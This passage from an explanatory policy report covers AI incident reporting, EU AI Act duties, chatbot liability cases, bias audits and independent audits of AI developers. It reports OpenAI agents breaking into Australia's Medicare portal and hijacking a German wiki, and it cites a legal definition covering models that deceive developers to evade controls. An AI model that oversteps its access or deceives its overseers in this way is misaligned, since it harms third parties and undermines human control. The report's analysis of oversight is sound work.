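California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as unauthorised access to a model's parameters or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, unless the developer was testing for this. Sidhu and colleagues point out that such deception can count as an incident before anyone is hurt, whereas the AI Act's definition requires actual harm.

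The Medicare breach would probably not have met either definition. The agent injured nobody and did no known serious damage, and the published accounts do not describe it deceiving OpenAI. If the state laws had covered the breach and their deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August in New York and by 27 August in California. Even then, Australia might not have benefited, because the reports would have gone to American authorities.

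A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, and it can even reward a company for not looking. OpenAI had to explain a breach to Australia because it went back through its old records. A developer that never checked would have had nothing to report. Regulators therefore need to require monitoring as well as prompt reports. The Australian review recommends that the government consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour.

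The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems probably binds nobody until the rules that decide which systems are high-risk apply. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones those rules, but not the chapter on reporting. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the European Commission's guidance on reporting to apply from August 2026, but Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists it as a draft.

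The Commission has started receiving reports about the largest general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that one came from OpenAI and concerned a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had sent it on time.

### What incident reports miss

Near misses are the largest gap in reporting. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically because they reveal hazards before anyone is hurt, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. If a nurse notices that a model has recommended ten times the right dose and corrects it, the AI Act does not require a report, even though staff at the next hospital to use the model might miss the same error.

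Small harms to many people can also be missed. Each customer misled by the loan assistant loses 150 euros, which nobody would call a serious incident, but together 1,200 of them lose 180,000 euros. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem. The bank could record one incident because there was one cause, or 1,200 because there were that many victims. A database that mixed the two methods could not show whether incidents were becoming more common.

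Even a completed report may be hard to use. The Commission's template has fields for the start date, end date and date of detection, but does not define them. For the loan assistant, the end date could be the day the firm corrected the answer or the day the last customer got her money back. The template covers harm to users, so harm to the brother who guaranteed a loan could go unreported. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a framework that covers more groups of people and includes a question about whether several AI systems interacted.

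The Commission asks for relatively little about causes at first and leaves the definitive explanation to a final report. This suits a two-day deadline, since few companies could find the cause of a failure that quickly. Under the OECD's framework, the first report should already describe causes in detail, including misuse and overreliance. Early answers may be guesses, so later reports need to correct them.

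Requiring companies to report everything could overwhelm the regulator. If 10,000 firms each reported ten minor mistakes a month and an official spent 15 minutes on each, the regulator would need 25,000 hours a month, or roughly 160 full-time staff. Companies could instead report serious incidents individually and send a monthly count of minor ones by type. Officials could then ask for details if one type suddenly became common.

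### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides many duties, including reporting, among organisations. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "downstream provider" puts a model into an AI system. In the invented case, the developer is the model's provider, the software firm is a downstream provider, and the bank is the deployer.

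The developer must give downstream providers enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, its usage policy, technical instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer may protect its trade secrets. The duty does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. A firm that builds on an exempt model may have to rely on whatever the model card contains.

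If the firm's product is high-risk, the firm must in turn give the deployer instructions that cover the product's accuracy, its known risks and the human oversight it needs. The deployer must follow them, assign competent people to oversee the system, and normally keep its logs for at least six months. The bank deletes ordinary conversations after 90 days, which would probably be too soon. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and the authorities.

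The Act treats a system as high-risk if it is intended to assess people's creditworthiness. The loan assistant only explains loans, so it is probably not high-risk. But anyone who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the bank let the assistant approve loans, the bank would take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system meets the rules.

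The original provider normally has to help with this by sharing information, but the law firm Steptoe notes an exception where that provider expressly ruled out changing the system into a high-risk one. The loan assistant's card rules out approving or refusing loans. If that wording is clear enough, the bank would have a provider's duties without a legal right to the original provider's help.

Changing a general-purpose model can also make someone its provider. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 set the threshold for this at a change that uses one third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ calculations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only its own changes.

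Fine-tuning rarely comes near this threshold. Suppose the original model learned from 15 trillion pieces of text, and the firm fine-tunes it on 500 conversations of 1,000 pieces each, three times over. The firm's training processes 1.5 million pieces, a ten-millionth of the original amount. It would have to process over three million times as much to become the model's provider. But Guo and colleagues found that even a small amount of harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, so the threshold is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. The firm is still responsible for the finished assistant as a system, but most of the Act's safety duties apply only if that system is high-risk.

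### When the duties begin

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley explains that technical standards were not ready, so companies could not be sure how to show that they complied. The Commission wanted to tie the new dates to the completion of those standards, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

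| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit, jobs or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

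The delay therefore does not help the developer of the model behind the loan assistant, who must already document that model. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendments as a general pause. For a continuing breach, the EU's AI Office can now impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

The EU AI Act treats older systems more leniently. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a stand-alone high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A firm that launched a loan-approval tool in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply to the same tool a month later. Because the firm would lose this advantage if it significantly changed the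 design, it might delay improvements that customers need.

The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The loan assistant is not one of them, because the firm built it on another company's model. National authorities also generally still supervise AI at financial institutions. A serious fault in the model could therefore involve the AI Office, while the bank answers to its usual supervisor for the output its customers read.

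### Air Canada's chatbot

A regulator can fine a company, but the fine does not repay a harmed customer, who needs a legal claim against somebody to recover her money. The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It said he could buy a ticket at once and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and it refused to pay. A tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

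Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

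The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had given it little evidence. The tribunal also did not consider whether a supplier should share the loss. But the same reasoning could apply to other companies, and they would find it hard to rebut. A bank that invites customers to ask a chatbot about their loans, for example, would struggle to argue that they should not have believed the answers.

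### Suing the supplier directly

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a person harmed by an AI system can sue the company that supplied it instead of the deployer. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, first sued in 2023. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him.

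Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, but in 2024 the federal court in California allowed claims against it to continue on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Workday could be liable for discrimination in rejecting applicants if employers had handed it that task. In 2025 the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age discrimination claim.

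In June 2026 a judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday (Sellers (2026), *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil (2026), *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called that argument "odd".

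These rulings let the case proceed but do not establish that Workday's software discriminated, which the company denies. A final judgment for Mobley would matter most to suppliers whose software makes or effectively makes decisions. An American supplier of a loan-approval tool might face a similar argument under laws against lending discrimination. The maker of an assistant that only explains loans would have much less to fear, because the bank has not delegated any decisions to the assistant.

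A lawsuit against a supplier can also reveal a pattern that separate claims against its customers would miss. An applicant rejected by 100 employers that use the same software may have too little evidence against any one of them, but the supplier's records could show how the software treated all applicants.

### Defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. The 1985 directive it replaces, which still applies to older products, did not make clear whether software counted.

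Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a patient becomes seriously ill as a result. She could claim against the company that made the system. If the model inside it was defective, she could also claim against the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a component. Each could owe her the full amount, and they would then divide the cost between themselves. A company that substantially modified the system outside the original manufacturer's control could also be liable as a manufacturer.

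A patient who cannot see how an AI system works will find it difficult to prove that the system is defective. A court can therefore order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the system was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the patient shows that this is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption, and is in a better position to do so if it has kept good records of its tests and the system's outputs.

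The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover money lost through bad advice. The bank's customer therefore cannot use it to recover her 150 euros, however defective the assistant was. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI companies' liability for fault but withdrew it in 2025, so she has to rely on national law about contracts and careless statements.

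### Who pays for the loan assistant's mistake

She would normally claim from the bank, because her contract is with the bank and the wrong answer appeared on its website. A European court would not have to follow *Moffatt*, but could easily reason similarly. The bank could reply that she had signed a contract stating the charge. It could also argue that the wrong answer cost her nothing, because she would have repaid early anyway or because she saved more than 150 euros in interest.

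For most customers, going to court over 150 euros is not worth the trouble, so the bank's decision to offer refunds matters more than the law. Suppose it refunds all 1,200 customers, at a cost of 180,000 euros. Whether it can recover any of this depends on the cause and on its contract with the firm:

| Cause of the wrong answer | Whom the bank could ask to repay it | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
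| The model's training | The firm, which could then turn to the developer | The developer's terms may exclude losses from wrong answers |
| The firm's one-sentence limit on replies | The firm | A cap on what the firm has to pay |
| The bank's outdated product sheet | Nobody | The bank supplied the sheet |
| A general answer that the customer took as a ruling on her own contract | Perhaps the firm | The bank approved the chat window's design |

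If the contract caps the firm's liability at one year's fees, or 100,000 euros, the bank would bear at least 80,000 euros of the loss even if the firm was entirely at fault. If the developer caused the mistake but its contract with the firm caps its liability at 20,000 euros, the firm could owe the bank 100,000 euros and recover only 20,000 from the developer. A small firm might go bankrupt, leaving the bank to bear nearly the whole loss. The bank could require the firm to carry insurance that covers wrong answers from AI.

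When two parties contributed to the loss, they will probably argue about their shares. If the bank's outdated sheet and the firm's one-sentence limit together misled the customer, both companies were at fault. A contract can require each to pay in proportion to its contribution, but someone still has to judge the proportions, which is much easier if both kept their records from the day of the incident.

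Companies can divide a loss among themselves by contract, but they cannot use that contract to take away the rights of people who never signed it. The bank cannot defeat a customer's claim by pointing to a clause in which the firm accepts all responsibility. It could warn customers in the chat window that answers may be wrong, but EU law on unfair contract terms limits how far a company can use such wording to escape its obligations to consumers. The Product Liability Directive goes further and forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

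The bank's legal role is also only partly open to negotiation. If it puts its own name on a high-risk system that another company made, the AI Act lets the two agree on who carries out the provider's duties. But if the bank gives the assistant the power to approve loans, the bank becomes the provider, even if the contract calls it "only a user". The firm could promise to pay the resulting fines, where national law allows this, but the regulator would still fine the bank.

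## Do these practices reduce harm?

These practices can reduce harm only if organisations adopt them and carry them out well, and even then they may not work. Large surveys cover adoption, and researchers have looked closely at how well organisations carry out a few of the practices. There is much less evidence on whether harm falls as a result. Some of the best comes from experiments on a single control, such as a trial in which doctors diagnosed invented cases better when they saw ratings of the AI's advice as well as the advice itself.

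### Hospitals that test their models

According to the University of Minnesota, Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 2,425 US hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify patients at high risk. Of those hospitals, 61% tested their models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% tested them for bias.

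The US government's health technology office has since compared the 2023 answers with those from 2024. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, give these figures for hospitals that use predictive models:

| Practice | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Only some models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
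|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Testing for bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Nong's figures are close to the first column, so they probably leave out hospitals that tested only some of their models. Including those hospitals, 80% tested for accuracy in 2023 and 82% in 2024. Hospitals that already tested some of their models therefore seem to have started testing more of them, while few other hospitals began testing.

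In 2024, only about 3% of hospitals said they did no accuracy testing of their models, but 15% did not know whether they did any. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who should know.

Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to test predictive models locally, Healthcare Dive reports. So were hospitals that had built their own models instead of using one from their patient-record supplier, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This is worrying because 80% of the hospitals with predictive models in 2024 used some from their patient-record supplier. The sepsis model from Epic, one such supplier, missed two thirds of cases at one hospital.

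These surveys are better evidence of whether hospitals adopted these practices than of how well they carried them out. A hospital that compared predictions with outcomes for 50 patients could give the same answer as one that studied 38,000 hospital stays, and neither had to say whether it acted on the results. Only 58% of hospitals responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024, and more careful hospitals may have been more likely to respond. Chang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size and ownership, but they could not adjust for how careful hospitals were.

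### New York's bias audits

The audits required by New York City's Local Law 144 are among the few compulsory practices whose quality can be examined. Since July 2023, employers that use certain software to score or select job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor measures how applicants of different races and sexes fare, and the employer must publish a summary and tell applicants about the software.

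The main result is the impact ratio, which is each group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate. If 50% of men and 35% of women pass, the women's ratio is 0.7. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. The New York law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 can still comply.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these audits in autumn 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found audits from 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

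The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software. Others may use it but give its score less weight than an interview, in which case the law may not apply. Employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

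Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a low ratio could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination claim. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the published audits, only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a later and larger collection of 44 reports, which took hundreds of hours to find and contained 116 audits up to November 2024. The results were less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier result, because those 386 ratios came from only 13 reports, or about 30 per report, and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53%.

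Many of the audits were poor evidence in either direction, because in 83% of them the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. For example, if 50% of men and 80 of 200 women pass, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.8. But if another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women who failed, then only 80 of 300 women passed and the ratio is 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this worst-case calculation for every group where they had the numbers, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%.

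About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In some of those, the auditor had generated the scores with a random number function, so those scores show almost nothing about how the software treats people. The law also lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same software, even though each company may set its own pass mark.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city department that enforces the law had found one. The department had relied largely on complaints, but applicants who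 don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm sells the bias audits that the law requires and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 17 practitioners and experts and concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. Interviews can reveal why auditors struggle, but they cannot measure discrimination. *Null Compliance* says that researchers cannot know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to detect. Nobody knows which employers use the software, and those that publish audits are unlikely to be typical.

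### Independent audits of AI developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met the White House's AI task force in December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each has until 31 December to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor to do the same. The agreement is voluntary and carries no penalty for missing the date, Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they have settled what the auditors should check.

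Illinois law will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law as an example of rules that were too narrow to change what employers do. An audit of the developer behind the loan assistant might be just as narrow. It could examine the developer's defences against hackers in detail without measuring how often the model gives bank customers wrong answers, and the developer could still advertise that it had passed.

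The terms of an audit can also keep unfavorable findings from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns assessors who work inside a developer, discusses exit clauses that let the developer block publication. The public may then learn only that a review took place. Developers do not always demand this control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR non-public information for one report without requiring their approval before publication.

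Evaluators may have reasons to favour the developers they assess. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI, overlook an evaluator's recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the rules cannot stop a developer from rewarding a friendly evaluator with future access. This is one critic's reading, and it identifies possible sources of bias without showing that any evaluator has been biased.

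Even an honest and thorough assessment reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports on leading models, published between March 2023 and August 2026, to see whether companies had acted on them. In these reports, 179 findings met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that it linked to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, so the share they neglected is probably lower, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

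One remedy is to make the follow-up part of the audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document its corrections and that the verifier then test the product again in the setting where people use it. The verifier would also check that the corrections had not caused new faults. A deployer would receive the findings about its own use without seeing the developer's secrets. The bank could then learn whether a correction to the model had improved the answers about repayment charges.

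### Why incident counts cannot settle the matter

It is hard to tell from the number of recorded AI incidents whether these practices reduce harm, because public databases collect only part of what happens, largely from news reports and submissions by the public. A customer who loses 150 euros and tells no one, for example, is not counted. The databases also differ in what they include. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near misses, while the definition behind the OECD's monitor requires actual harm.

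The number of people using AI is also growing, and so is interest in reporting its mistakes. These invented figures show how misleading a simple count can be:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with chatbots | 10 million | 30 million |
| Conversations that cause harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Total harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that somebody reports | 5% | 10% |
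| Incidents in the database | 50 | 150 |

The number of incidents in the database has tripled from 50 to 150, although each conversation has become half as risky. Total harm has risen by half, which matters to the public but does not mean that the controls have failed. Nobody could work out the changes in risk per conversation and total harm from the incident counts without also knowing the number of conversations and the share of harm that people report.

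Good monitoring makes the problem worse, because a bank that looks for mistakes will record more of them than a bank that never checks.

### What a convincing study would compare

A convincing study would compare similar organisations with and without a practice, and measure harm the same way in each. Comparing patients at the hospitals in Nong's survey would not be enough. Hospitals that test their models tend to have more money, so their patients might do better even if the testing achieved nothing.

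Random assignment avoids this problem. If 40 banks wanted independent validation of their loan assistants, but there were only enough validators for 20 this year, researchers could choose the 20 by lot and let the others follow next year. At the end of the first year, reviewers who did not know which banks had gone first would check a random sample of conversations from all 40 against the customers' contracts. They would also count how often each assistant declined to answer, since an assistant can avoid every mistake by refusing every question.

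The study would have to be large. If validation cut wrong answers from 1% to 0.5%, the reviewers would need about 4,700 conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut them from 0.1% to 0.05%, they would need about 47,000 from each group, and reading them all at two minutes per conversation would take more than 3,000 hours. Both figures assume that conversations are independent, but one outdated product sheet can cause hundreds of mistakes at the same bank, so the researchers would need more conversations and preferably more banks.

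A study like this could show whether validation prevents common mistakes, but not whether any practice prevents a disaster that might happen once in ten years.

### Failure rates that nobody knows

Banks and engineers developed many of their risk management methods for things that fail often enough to have a measurable failure rate. A bank can look up how many of its past borrowers defaulted, and a manufacturer can run 1,000 pumps until they break. Critics of applying these methods to AI point out that nobody has such a record for a new general-purpose model in a job it has never done, and that the developer may replace the model before anyone can compile one.

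Ziosi and colleagues give this criticism some support. The process they describe requires an organisation to estimate how likely a harm is. But most risk standards for AI, including ISO/IEC 42001, which the software firm might be certified against, mainly address systems with narrow tasks. The technology is changing too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form, and some newer safety practices may undermine established risk management.

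They still consider risk management useful. Some of the problems they list arise because organisations don't do what experts already agree on, rather than because the science is missing. For example, the bank doesn't need new research to know that it should remove last year's product sheet from the assistant's folder.

The best reply to the critics is that a control can catch ordinary failures even if nobody knows how often they occur. The firm had no earlier failure rate for fixed-rate loans, but its test was still worth doing, even if it missed some faults, because it gave the bank reason to send questions about those loans to staff.

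The reply is weaker for failures that are both rare and severe. Before an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, there was little experience to show how likely such an event was, and testing the agent on ordinary research tasks might never have revealed the risk. For such failures, controls that limit the damage are more useful than controls that depend on a forecast. An agent with no route to the internet is much less likely to break into a government website, even if nobody knows how likely it is to try.

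Imperfect controls can also increase harm if people trust them too much. Suppose a bank uses a model to draft letters to customers, 2% of the drafts contain a mistake, and staff catch 60% of those before posting. Mistakes reach 0.8% of customers. The bank then has the model validated and corrects some faults, which lowers the error rate to 1.5%. If this reassures the bank so much that it stops checking the letters, mistakes will reach 1.5% of customers, nearly twice the previous rate.
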